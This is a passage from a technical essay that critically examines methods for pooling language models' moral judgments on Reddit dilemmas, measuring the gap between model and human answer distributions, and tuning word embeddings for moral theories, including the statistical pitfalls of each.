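where k is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors. With these two correlations, four models would be worth about 2.5 or 1.8 independent ones. One crude correction is to shrink the combined evidence in the same proportion, by raising the likelihood ratio of 179 to the power 2.5/4 or 1.8/4. The consensus for four scores of 0.6 then drops from 0.994 to about 0.96 or 0.92. This is only an illustration, since both studies used questions with known answers and neither measured the errors of these four models on moral dilemmas.

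The four models' errors are probably somewhat correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer, and OpenAI made two of the four. All four also judged from summaries written by GPT-4o mini, which was one of the annotators. If a summary leaves out a detail that would have changed people's minds, none of the models receives it, and their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is.

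Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. For moral dilemmas, the closest thing to a trusted example is a case that people have judged.

### How well does the consensus match people?

Yuan and colleagues collected human judgments on 400 of the dilemmas through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific. Participants rated the behaviour under deontology and utilitarianism on a six-point scale from "totally immoral" to "totally moral", with no neutral option. The researchers counted the lower three points as immoral and the upper three as acceptable, then checked how often the consensus fell on the same side.

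| Dilemmas, by human rating | Deontology | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| "Totally" moral or immoral | 67.53% | 77.92% |
| The above, plus plainly "moral" or "immoral" | 60.40% | 69.31% |
| All 400, including "slightly" | 56.25% | 60.75% |

Agreement was highest where people had no doubts, as one would expect if the consensus carries some information about human views. Over all 400 dilemmas, though, it was low. Flipping a coin would match people about half the time, and the margin of error with 400 cases is about 5 percentage points, so the deontology result is only just above chance. Always giving people's more common verdict might have done as well or better, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how often people chose each side. They also don't report the number of clear cases. The two percentages in the first row would fit 52 and 60 matches out of 77, which would make the margin of error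 there about 10 points.

Some of the disagreement may not come from errors in the consensus. People differ among themselves, and those without training in philosophy may understand "deontology" in different ways. Participants also gave their own judgment, while the models estimated the public's. Even closer agreement would only have shown that the consensus tends to fall on the right side of 0.5. Testing γ as a probability would require checking whether people find about 70 per cent of the dilemmas with γ near 0.70 acceptable.

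In a separate comparison on ten dilemmas, including the case of the man and the cat, the consensus matched the Asian group on 14 of 20 verdicts and the European group on 10. The two groups matched each other on 14. In one case, an uncle traded away a games console he had given his nephews, in exchange for furniture, after they neglected school and ignored repeated warnings. Both groups found this acceptable under both theories, but the consensus under both was that it was immoral. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such a divergence can offer a valuable alternative perspective. That may be true of the models' arguments, but if agreement with people counts as support for the consensus and disagreement counts as a valuable alternative, no human answer could count against it.

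### Discussion instead of pooling

Models could also reach a joint judgment through discussion, which changes their individual answers. Statistical pooling instead uses a formula to combine answers that each model gave alone.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgments models make alone with those they make in groups. It tested six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen 3 32B and QwQ. In the solo condition, a model rated the acceptability of the act in a dilemma from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to reach a consensus, and gave a rating each round. Each copy then wrote a private reflection with a final rating.

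Groups of models were more willing than single models to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of others, such as pushing someone to their death to save five. The conference poster by Keshmirian and colleagues reports an overall shift of 0.635 in log-odds on these "personal" dilemmas, so the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.9 times as high in groups. The shift was 0.736 for pairs and 0.554 for groups of three. When the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch, the shift was not significant. Across models, the shift ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where it was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

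One discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues print in full shows how much ratings can change. In the dilemma, an enemy doctor will perform fatal experiments on one of a parent's two children, and the parent must choose which one, or the doctor will take both. The two copies first rated making the choice 2 and 3. Each praised the other's reasoning and often raised its own rating, until both reached 6. In their private reflections they gave 7 and 6. Averaging the opening ratings would have given 2.5, and a method that treats low scores as evidence of immorality would probably have given a lower number.

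That is a single example, and the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of talking to others. The solo model wrote one reply, while each group member wrote six before its reflection, so some of the shift might come from longer deliberation. A fairer comparison would let a single model reconsider its own answer six times.

Human groups shift in the same direction as groups of models, apparently for different reasons. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes the human shift to greater attention to consequences, whereas some models became less sensitive to moral rules and others became more impartial. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021) gives highlights of an earlier experiment with people, in which discussion made the group's verdict more utilitarian but left individual judgments unchanged. People had agreed to a verdict they did not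 necessarily share, so a negotiated verdict can be a poor guide to the distribution of views in a group.

Another weakness of discussions between different models is that the result depends on how they are organised. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 Reddit dilemmas on which commenters disagreed strongly. When two models answered at the same time and then saw each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its initial verdict in 0.6 to 3.1 per cent of dilemmas, while the other two did so in 28 to 41 per cent.

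When the three models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 conformed the most. Each earlier vote for a verdict in the same round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing that verdict by about 9, but had almost no effect on Claude. Nearly 90 per cent of debates between the two ended in agreement after one round if Claude answered first, compared with about 40 per cent if GPT-4.1 did. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, so the result for any single dilemma is uncertain, but the pattern over 1,000 dilemmas is clear. A target taken from such a debate would partly depend on the order of answers. Pooling avoids this because the scores can be multiplied in any order. It also keeps the original scores, so anyone who doubts the assumption of independence can recalculate the target without it.

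## How is the mismatch with the target measured?

An optimisation run needs a measure of how far the model's answers are from each dilemma's target. The measure researchers report afterwards isn't always the one they optimised. No measure has become standard, so *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024) reports five.

### One mismatch, several scores

Suppose 60 per cent of people find an action acceptable, and a model assigns "acceptable" a probability of 0.95. P is the target distribution and Q is the model's distribution, and pᵢ and qᵢ are their probabilities for answer i.

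Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.35 + 0.35) = 0.35

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of people who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. With only two possible answers, it equals the difference between the two approval rates, so the gaps that Russo and colleagues measured on Reddit dilemmas are total variation distances.

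Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares ratios instead of differences:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) = −0.276 + 0.832 = 0.556

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. The divergence comes from the minority's answer, which the model gives only an eighth of its target probability. If the model gave that answer zero probability, the divergence would be infinite. This makes KL awkward to use on sampled answers, because a model with a 95/5 split has a 19 per cent chance of never saying "unacceptable" in 32 samples.

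The direction of the KL divergence also matters. From model to target, KL(Q‖P) is 0.333, and it would be only 0.511 for a model that always said "acceptable". *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) uses the target-to-model direction because the two directions behave differently when a target has more than one peak. Only the target-to-model direction heavily penalises a model for leaving out an answer that many people give.

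Cross-entropy is closely related:

H(P,Q) = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = H(P) + KL(P‖Q) = 0.673 + 0.556 = 1.229

H(P) is the entropy of people's answers, which measures how divided they are. Tuning can't change it, so any reduction in cross-entropy is an equal reduction in KL divergence. A perfect model would score 0.673 on this dilemma and less on one where people agree, so raw cross-entropy values are hard to compare across dilemmas. The formula also has to use the full split of people's answers. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024) distinguishes this "soft" loss from a "hard" one that uses a single label per item. If that label is the majority's verdict, the model that minimizes the hard loss gives that verdict every time.

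Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint M, which here is 77.5/22.5:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) = ½ (0.077 + 0.118) = 0.097

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Published values may use a different logarithm base, and the mismatch here would be 0.14 in base 2. Some papers, including *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (2020) and *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which here is 0.31 when the divergence is in nats.

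The table shows how each measure scores different models against the 60/40 target:

| Model's split | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | KL, target to model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.673 |
| 25/75 | 0.35 | 0.064 | 0.274 | 0.947 |
| 95/5 | 0.35 | 0.097 | 0.556 | 1.229 |
| 99/1 | 0.39 | 0.143 | 1.175 | 1.848 |
| 100/0 | 0.40 | 0.164 | infinite | infinite |

The 25/75 model usually gives the verdict that most people reject, while the 95/5 model nearly always gives the majority verdict. Total variation is the same for both. Jensen–Shannon and KL divergence are lower for the 25/75 model because it puts less of its probability on a single verdict. Someone who cares mainly about the majority verdict would rank the 95/5 model higher.

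### When the answers have an order

None of these measures accounts for how far apart two answers are. Suppose people can call an act clearly acceptable, somewhat acceptable, somewhat unacceptable or clearly unacceptable, and they split 40/20/20/20. A model that answers 30/30/20/20 has shifted 10 percentage points by one step, while a model that answers 30/20/20/30 has shifted them by three. Both models have the same total variation (0.10), and the same Jensen–Shannon and KL scores.

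Wasserstein distance is the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves. For ordered answers, one can calculate it by adding up the differences between the cumulative shares:

W = Σ |F_P(i) − F_Q(i)|

where F(i) is the share of answers at or below option i. The people's cumulative shares are 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The first model's are 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so its distance is 0.10. The second model's are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1, so its distance is 0.30.

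*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on predicting how human annotators disagree. Earlier rounds scored predictions with cross-entropy, which later work found to behave counterintuitively. The organisers replaced it with Wasserstein distance for rating scales and Manhattan distance (the sum of absolute differences, or twice the total variation) for unordered labels. Jo similarly scores ordered survey answers with Wasserstein distance and open-ended quiz answers with total variation.

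Wasserstein distance usually treats all steps between adjacent ratings as equal. On a moral scale, moving from "somewhat acceptable" to "somewhat unacceptable" reverses the verdict, while moving from "somewhat acceptable" to "clearly acceptable" only strengthens it. A researcher who thinks the reversal matters more has to assign it a larger distance.

Researchers often turn the distance into an alignment score. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) divides it by its maximum, the number of options minus one, and subtracts the result from 1. Such scores can overstate the match. In the example above, a model that predicted that every respondent would answer "somewhat acceptable" would have a Wasserstein distance of 1.0 out of 3, and so an alignment score of 0.67, even though it predicted no disagreement among them.

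### Errors on survey totals

For their six survey indices, Masoud and colleagues minimise the mean absolute error,

L = (1/6) Σ |dₖ − dₖ*|

where dₖ is the model's score on index k and dₖ* is the country's published score. This rewards the right totals, however the model reaches them. In the long-term orientation index, 40 × (m13 − m14) + 25 × (m19 − m22) + C, answers of 3, 2, 4 and 4 give 40 + C, and so do answers of 5, 4, 1 and 1. The two sets disagree on every question, but the objective can't tell them apart.

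The error also changes in large jumps. Raising the answer to question 13 by one point adds 40 to the index, which can change the six-index average by 6.7 points.

### The right average and the wrong dilemmas

Even a good measure can mislead if researchers average the answers before comparing them. In this invented example, both models match people's overall approval rate exactly:

| | People | Model A | Model B |
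|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Dilemma 2 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Dilemma 3 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Dilemma 4 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Average approval | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average gap per dilemma | – | 60 points | 30 points |

Averaging the size of the gap on each dilemma always gives a figure at least as large as the gap between the model's average and the target's average, because errors in opposite directions cancel when the judgments are averaged first.

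Some studies compare entropies to test whether a model is uncertain where people are divided. This comparison can't detect reversed verdicts, because a 90/10 split has the same entropy as a 10/90 split. Model A's entropy matches the target's on all four dilemmas, even though its verdicts are reversed.

Real models make similar errors. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared models' answers about affordable housing with people's in 27 groups, each a combination of political party, housing tenure and survey item. OLMo had a mean absolute error of 0.403, but its average answers were essentially uncorrelated with people's across the groups (r = −0.01). Gemma 2 had the highest correlation, 0.80, though its typical error was larger than Phi's. The variance of Qwen's answers within a group was typically about a tenth of the variance of people's answers.

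*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on an unpublished experiment on instant-noodle purchases in South Korea, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The baseline predicted the pooled distribution of human answers for every experimental condition, much as Model B ignores the dilemma. No language model predicted the distribution of quantities bought better than this baseline, including models that matched people's means well.

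*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) splits the gap between distributions into a mismatch in the mean and a mismatch in the spread. This would be useful for tuned embeddings, since a learned vector might shift a model's average verdict without making its answers more varied.

### What F1 leaves out

Yuan and colleagues trained their embeddings to reduce both the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the consensus and a penalty for changing the words' meaning. But the main results they report are F1 scores and each model's estimated reliability. To compute F1, they label every probability or score "acceptable" if it is above a threshold and "immoral" otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5 and a target of 0.60, model scores of 0.51, 0.60 and 0.99 all count as equally correct.

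F1 can even be higher for the model that is further from the target. Suppose the targets for five dilemmas are 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.45 and 0.40. A model that outputs 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 gets every label right and has an F1 of 100, but it misses the targets by 0.41 on average. A model that outputs 0.48 for the first three and 0.52 for the other two gets every label wrong and has an F1 of 0, but its average miss is 0.11.

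The problem is less severe when the targets are close to 0 or 1, as many are under the pooling method that Yuan and colleagues use, because converting a target of 0.99 to a label loses little information. Even so, a higher F1 means only that more of the model's scores fall on the right side of the threshold, whether they moved from 0.49 to 0.51 or from 0.49 to 0.99.

F1 also depends on how common each label is. If half of the dilemmas are acceptable under the consensus, a model that calls every dilemma acceptable still scores 66.7, because it finds all of the acceptable ones and half of its labels are correct.

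### The score of a perfect model

Human targets come from samples, so even a model that matched the population exactly would not score zero. For example, the Reddit comparison has about 32 human and 32 model judgments per dilemma. If both sets were independent draws from a population split 50/50, their proportions would still usually differ by chance.

1. The share saying "acceptable" in n draws has variance p(1 − p)/n.
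2. The difference between two such shares has variance 2p(1 − p)/n, which is 0.0156 for p = 0.5 and n = 32. Its standard deviation is 0.125.
3. The difference follows roughly a normal distribution centred on zero. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation.
4. The expected gap is therefore 0.80 × 0.125, or about 0.10.

This is the noise floor. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, give a general formula for a sample of n people compared with the true distribution over any number of answers:

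E[TV] ≈ ½ √(2/(πn)) Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

When the model's answers are also a sample of size n, the formula's result must be multiplied by √2. In a check of the formula, random halves of real survey respondents differed by 1.01 to 1.02 times the predicted amount.

The floor is lower where people agree. With 32 judgments on each side, it is about 0.04 for a 95/5 split. Averaged over the five equal-sized bands of agreement in the Reddit data, using the midpoint of each band, it is about 0.08. The models' original gaps of 0.22 to 0.34 are far above that, so they are real. But the 0.08 that Russo and colleagues report for Dynamic Moral Profiling is about what a perfect model would score, which leaves almost no room for error in a method that samples value profiles from broad topics.

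On the most evenly split dilemmas, the reported gap of 0.05 is smaller than the average gap of 0.07 expected from sampling alone with 32 independent model answers, even if the human share were known exactly. Lowering the expected gap to 0.05 would take about 64 answers per dilemma. Contested posts may have attracted more comments than others, or the model's answers may have varied less than independent draws.

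For a 50/50 split, asking the model 200 times instead of 32 would lower the floor from 0.10 to about 0.076, and reading the model's probabilities directly would lower it to 0.07. Lowering it further requires more human respondents. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a group of 15 respondents gives a less stable target than one of 350. For an evenly split yes-or-no question, the formula gives a floor of 0.10 for the group of 15 and 0.02 for the group of 350.

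The distance between a model and people is easier to interpret alongside the distance between two groups of people. In the housing study, the total variation distance between Qwen and people averaged 0.56, compared with 0.10 between two matched human samples. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) reports a similar distance, 0.49, between a group of models and human annotators labelling speeches, but two groups of annotators differed by 0.45. The models in that study were therefore nearly as close to the annotators as the annotators were to one another.

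Subtracting the floor from a measured gap can overcorrect. If people split 50/50 and a model 70/30, the true gap is 0.20, and samples of 32 would give about 0.205 on average. Subtracting a floor of 0.10 would leave roughly half the true gap. Noise matters most when the true gap is small, because taking the absolute difference then stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. Rennard and Xypolopoulos point out that squared differences avoid this problem, since the expected squared gap is exactly the true squared gap plus the sampling variances.

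### Which objectives give a direction

The backward calculation that adjusts a vector needs a gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the vector's numbers affects the objective. Cross-entropy, KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence have gradients because they change smoothly with the model's probabilities. Total variation and Wasserstein distance also have gradients, except at points where one of the differences is exactly zero. *Crowd-Calibrator* trained models with cross-entropy, Jensen–Shannon divergence and squared error.

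Cross-entropy and Jensen–Shannon divergence can have gradients of very different sizes. For the 95/5 model and the 60/40 target, the slope with respect to the model's log-odds of "acceptable" is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 for cross-entropy and 0.04 for Jensen–Shannon divergence. For a 99/1 model, the cross-entropy slope rises to 0.39 and the Jensen–Shannon slope falls to 0.016. Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore gives small gradients for the most overconfident models, although many optimisers rescale their steps, which offsets part of the difference.

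F1 provides no useful gradient. A small change in a score usually changes no labels, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, and F1 jumps when a label flips. The survey objective that Masoud and colleagues use has the same problem, because they read the model's written answers with its randomness turned off. They use differential evolution, which varies the prompts and keeps the best, and needs only each candidate's final score.

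The survey objective is non-differentiable because of how Masoud and colleagues read the answers, although they describe it as non-differentiable by construction. The index formulas are weighted sums, so replacing each written answer with the model's average answer, calculated from its probabilities for the five options, would make the indices change smoothly and give the mean absolute error a gradient almost everywhere. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which the open-weight models in their experiments provide.

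## Can retraining the words for moral theories bring a model into line?

Yuan and colleagues retrained only the embeddings of words such as "deontology", minimising Jensen–Shannon divergence to bring an outlying model closer to the consensus of several models. In their best result, Llama 2 13B's F1 score for agreement with the consensus rose from 37.68 to 58.96. The tuning changed the scores that the model wrote, but much of the gain depends on how F1 treats neutral scores, and the experiment gives little evidence that the model came to understand deontology better.

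### How the tuning works

The procedure has four steps.

1. Compare each model's verdicts with the consensus under each theory, and look for a model with a low F1. In the main experiment this was Llama 2 13B, on deontology and utilitarianism.
2. Add new tokens to its vocabulary that start as copies of the pieces of the theory's name. "Deontology" has three pieces ("de", "ont" and "ology") and "utilitarianism" has four ("util", "itar", "ian" and "ism").
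3. Attach a small output layer, with random initial weights, that produces two probabilities, one for "acceptable" and one for "immoral".
4. Freeze everything else, and adjust the new embeddings and the output layer to minimise a loss.

The loss has two parts, with equal weight:

loss = JS(P, Q) + (1/N) Σ (1 − cos θₖ)

P is the consensus on a dilemma, written as the pair (γ, 1 − γ), and Q is the pair of probabilities from the output layer. N is the number of word pieces, and θₖ is the angle between the new embedding of piece k and the original. The second part is the average cosine distance, a penalty meant to preserve the word's meaning. The distance is 0 for a vector that still points the same way, 0.13 for one that has turned by 30 degrees and 1 for one that has turned by 90.

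This penalty keeps the vectors fairly close to their original directions. With unchanged embeddings, an output layer that always gave 50/50 would have a loss of at most 0.216, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between 50/50 and complete certainty. Any solution that improves on this must have an average cosine distance below 0.216. If all the vectors turn equally, each turns less than about 38 degrees.

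But the penalty doesn't restrict the vectors' length. Doubling every number in a vector leaves its direction unchanged, so the cosine distance stays at 0. Length matters in a Llama model because each layer rescales its input to a standard length before computing with it, then adds the result to the original, unrescaled vector. If an embedding is twice as long, the first layer's addition is half as large relative to it, so context changes the word's vector less.

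Learned embeddings sometimes become unusually long. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues noticed this when they trained new words for Google's Gemma 3 4B model in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). Adding a penalty on length tended to improve performance somewhat when they trained with varied prompts. *CoLLEGe* (2024), which uses a network to generate embeddings for new words from example sentences, also reports vectors much longer than those of ordinary tokens. Yuan and colleagues don't give the lengths of their tuned vectors.

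### Training and re-evaluation

The training data came from the 42,501 summarised Reddit dilemmas that the models had scored to form the consensus. For each theory, Yuan and colleagues discarded dilemmas from the larger class until there were as many acceptable ones as immoral ones. They split the remaining dilemmas into training (80 per cent), validation (10 per cent) and test (10 per cent) sets, and tuned the words for each theory separately. One pass through the data took about four hours on a single data-centre GPU, mainly because the software restored all the other embeddings after every step.

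They then put the tuned tokens into the model, had it write new acceptability scores, recomputed the consensus with those scores and calculated F1 again. They did this with three groups of models. The first contained Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and the second added Moonshot. The third contained only Llama models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B.

The table gives the tuned model's F1 in each group. In the last column, a score of exactly 0.5 counts as "acceptable" instead of "immoral".

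| Group and tuned model | Theory | F1 before → after | F1 with neutral scores as "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models, Llama 2 13B | Deontology | 37.68 → 58.96 | 56.63 → 68.12 |
| Four models, Llama 2 13B | Utilitarianism | 41.55 → 49.76 | 65.57 → 68.53 |
| Five models, Llama 2 13B | Deontology | 38.84 → 44.88 | 57.57 → 60.18 |
| Five models, Llama 2 13B | Utilitarianism | 40.84 → 46.74 | 65.31 → 67.57 |
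| Four Llama models, Llama 2 7B | Deontology | 39.82 → 37.89 | not reported |
| Four Llama models, Llama 2 7B | Utilitarianism | 43.08 → 39.05 | not reported |

The gain on deontology was 21 points when the consensus came from four models and 6 when it came from five, although the tuned model, the theory and the dilemmas were the same. Yuan and colleagues suggest that Moonshot, which had an F1 of only 58.90 on deontology, made the consensus noisier. But GPT-3.5, which was in both groups, had a lower F1 on deontology. The difference might also come from the tuning, since two runs that start from different random output layers can end with different embeddings. Repeating each run several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance, but Yuan and colleagues report only one result per group.

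### How good is an F1 of 59?

In the robustness test, a random annotator that ignored the dilemmas had an F1 of 49.63 on deontology and 47.38 on utilitarianism. Before tuning, Llama 2 13B scored lower on both theories. After tuning with four models, it scored 9 points above the random annotator on deontology and 2 points above on utilitarianism. After tuning with five models, it probably still scored below the random annotator on both.

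The random annotator's scores can also be used to calculate p, the share of dilemmas that are acceptable under the consensus. An annotator that says "acceptable" at random half the time has an F1 of p / (p + 0.5), so p is about 0.49 for deontology and 0.45 for utilitarianism. A model that called every dilemma acceptable would have an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), or about 66% for deontology and 62% for utilitarianism. The tuned model's main scores are below both figures.

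F1 is low for any model that rarely outputs "acceptable", even if it is usually right when it does, so Llama 2 13B's low score doesn't mean that it judges worse than chance. A model can also raise its F1 simply by outputting "acceptable" more often, so a higher score isn't necessarily a sign of better judgment.

### Neutral scores

When Yuan and colleagues counted neutral scores as acceptable, Llama 2 13B's F1 on deontology rose from 37.68 to 56.63 before any tuning. This rule change added 19 points, compared with 21 from retraining the embeddings. On utilitarianism, it added 24 points, compared with 8 from retraining. The researchers infer that Llama 2 13B and GPT-3.5 often give neutral scores.

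An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a model judges 100 dilemmas, of which 50 are acceptable under the consensus:

| Model's score | Dilemmas | Acceptable under the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 20 | 15 |
| Exactly 0.5 | 30 | 18 |
| Below 0.5 | 50 | 17 |

If neutral scores count as immoral, the model calls 20 dilemmas acceptable and is right about 15, so its F1 is 2 × 15 / (20 + 50), or 43. If they count as acceptable, it calls 50 dilemmas acceptable and is right about 33, so its F1 is 66. Tuning that raised every score of 0.50 to 0.51 would have the same effect as counting neutral scores as acceptable, without helping the model tell acceptable from immoral behaviour.

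Under the alternative rule, the gains from tuning shrink to 11 points on deontology and 3 on utilitarianism with four models, and to between 2 and 3 points on each with five models. Some gain remains in every case, so tuning did more than break ties.

The rule also affects which theories appear to need tuning. When neutral scores count as immoral, Llama 2 13B's two lowest scores in the four-model group are on deontology and utilitarianism, followed by commonsense morality at 45.06. When they count as acceptable, its lowest score is on commonsense morality, at 51.00, and utilitarianism is slightly ahead of virtue. An operator following the same procedure would then have had no particular reason to tune utilitarianism.

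The reliability parameters suggest that the tuned model mostly became more approving. With four models, its average score rose from 0.529 to 0.552 on dilemmas that the consensus treats as acceptable, and from 0.401 to 0.420 on those it treats as immoral. The difference between the two averages hardly changed, moving from 0.128 to 0.132 with four models and from 0.129 to 0.127 with five. By the method's own standard, a reliable model averages near 0 on immoral dilemmas, so the rise in that average was in the wrong direction.

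These averages cover all five theories, which dilutes the effect of tuning two of them. If scores for the other three stayed the same, the scores for deontology and utilitarianism rose by about 0.05 on both acceptable and immoral dilemmas, and the difference between the two kinds of dilemma grew by about 0.01. Separate parameters for each theory would give a clearer answer. The written scores still remained close to the middle of the scale, although the consensus values used in training are often near 0 or 1.

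Yuan and colleagues seek coherence rather than truth, so they distinguish plausible minority views from systematic errors that probably reflect a misunderstanding of the theory. This distinction reasonably answers the objection that moral dilemmas have no correct labels, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 13B misunderstood deontology. They interpret scores near 0.5 as a sign of ambiguity or moral tension, yet they count neutral answers as "immoral" when calculating their main F1 scores. Some of the apparent misunderstanding may therefore come from neutral answers, which a model would sometimes need to give to match a divided population.

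### A different prompt and a different output

The training loss depends on an output layer that isn't used in the evaluation, where the model writes its scores as text. That layer could learn to predict the consensus from the model's existing hidden states, with little contribution from the new embeddings, so a fall in the training loss wouldn't show that the embeddings had changed in a useful way.

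The evaluation avoids this problem, since any systematic change in the written scores must come from the embeddings. But the training did not directly reward the model for writing better scores, so the improvement is a side effect, which may be why it varied so much between groups.

The training and evaluation prompts also differed. The training prompt gives the dilemma first and ends with a question about whether the behaviour is acceptable considering the concept of deontology. The evaluation prompt starts with one-sentence definitions of all five theories, followed by the dilemma and a request for percentages and reasons under each theory. Because a Llama model processes text from left to right, the tuned word could affect how the model processed the dilemma in the evaluation, where the word came first, but not in training, where it came after.

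Yuan and colleagues also don't make clear exactly where they used the tuned tokens, saying only that they integrated them into the model. They copied the lower-case token "de", but the evaluation prompt capitalises "Deontology", which would normally start with a different token, so they would have had to insert the new tokens deliberately.

Yuan and colleagues don't report two controls that would help separate the effect of the consensus from the effect of altering a word. The first is to turn the embeddings by the same angle in a random direction, to see whether any disturbance makes the model less neutral. The second is to train on a shuffled consensus, where each dilemma has another dilemma's target. If F1 rose about as much with the shuffled targets as with the real ones, the gain would not come from anything the consensus captures about the dilemmas.

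### A moving target and familiar dilemmas

Llama 2 13B helped form the consensus it was tuned to match, so when its scores changed, the consensus changed too. The other three models' scores stayed the same, so any change in their F1 comes from the new consensus. On deontology, their F1 fell by 0.1 to 1.6 points. When neutral scores were counted as acceptable, it rose by 0.1 to 1.5 points. These changes are consistent with a slight shift in the consensus towards "acceptable", following the tuned model.

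Yuan and colleagues acknowledge these adjustments and consider them minor. The small changes for the other models support that view. The shift is unlikely to explain much of a 21-point gain, but it could explain a larger share of a gain of 2 or 3 points. Computing the consensus from the other models alone, and keeping it fixed, would remove the problem.

The re-evaluation also used the same dilemmas as before. The paper describes a test set but gives no separate score for it. About 49 per cent of the dilemmas were acceptable under deontology, so balancing the classes removed few dilemmas, and nearly 80 per cent of those in the re-evaluation would have been in the training set. For utilitarianism, the figure would be about 72 per cent.

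This would be more serious if the researchers had retrained the whole model. Each embedding in Llama 2 13B has 5,120 numbers, so the three pieces of "deontology" have 15,360 in total. The same three vectors are used for every dilemma, and they can't easily store tens of thousands of separate answers. Training could still give them a bias specific to these summaries, such as towards approval, that would not suit other kinds of moral question. Scores on the test set would have revealed any memorisation with little extra work, but not a bias that suits Reddit posts in general.

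Yuan and colleagues also did not compare the tuned model with people. The consensus matched human verdicts on deontology only 56 per cent of the time, so a model that moved closer to the consensus could end up no closer to human opinion, or further from it.

### When the group contains only Llama models

In the third group, tuning lowered Llama 2 7B's F1 by 2 points on deontology and 4 on utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drops to the group's consensus, which contained little to learn from because most of the Llama models were uncertain and agreed poorly with one another. They see the failure as a strength, because the method does not "fabricate a consensus where none exists".

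The consensus formula doesn't support that description. With the reliability parameters estimated for the Llama group, a unanimous score of 0.6 gives a consensus of 0.98, and a unanimous 0.4 gives 0.06, so the consensus is nearly as extreme as in the mixed group of four. When the Llama models disagree, it will often be closer to 0.5. But the method still produces a number for every dilemma and trains on it, without checking whether the models agree enough to make tuning worthwhile.

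On utilitarianism, one member of the group, Llama 3 8B, agreed well with the consensus before the tuning. Its F1 was 78.87, about the same as the best models in the mixed group. The consensus may therefore have mainly reflected one model's judgments, and the tuning may have failed because Llama 2 7B couldn't learn to imitate that model through a few embeddings.

The experiment changed the group and the tuned model at the same time, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Tuning Llama 2 7B towards the mixed group's consensus would show whether the model was the obstacle, and tuning Llama 2 13B towards the Llama consensus would show whether the group was.

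Yuan and colleagues treat an improvement from tuning as evidence that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge, and a failure as a possible sign that the consensus is poor or the model has too little capacity. But better agreement with a target shows that a model can learn that target, and a model could also learn a target that is coherent but mistaken.

### Did the word's meaning change?

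To examine the tuned embeddings, Yuan and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the tokens in each theory's name, before and after tuning, and found the 3,000 tokens closest to each average. For each theory, they selected a few tokens that were on both lists and had related meanings, such as "policy" and "law" for deontology. They then reduced the embeddings to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, and to two with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together.

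On the resulting map, the tuned "de" and "ont" stay near the originals, while the tuned "ology" moves towards the related words. The researchers take this as a sign that the tuned tokens also align with relevant concepts. For utilitarianism, the tuned "ian" moved away from the original.

The map is weak evidence because the penalty in the loss would keep the pieces near their originals whatever the model learned, and the map shows only words that the researchers chose for their relevance from among those close to both versions. Distances on a t-SNE map can also be misleading, because t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than the distances between them. A stronger test would measure, in the full 5,120 dimensions, whether "ology" moved toward "law" more than toward a large set of unrelated words.

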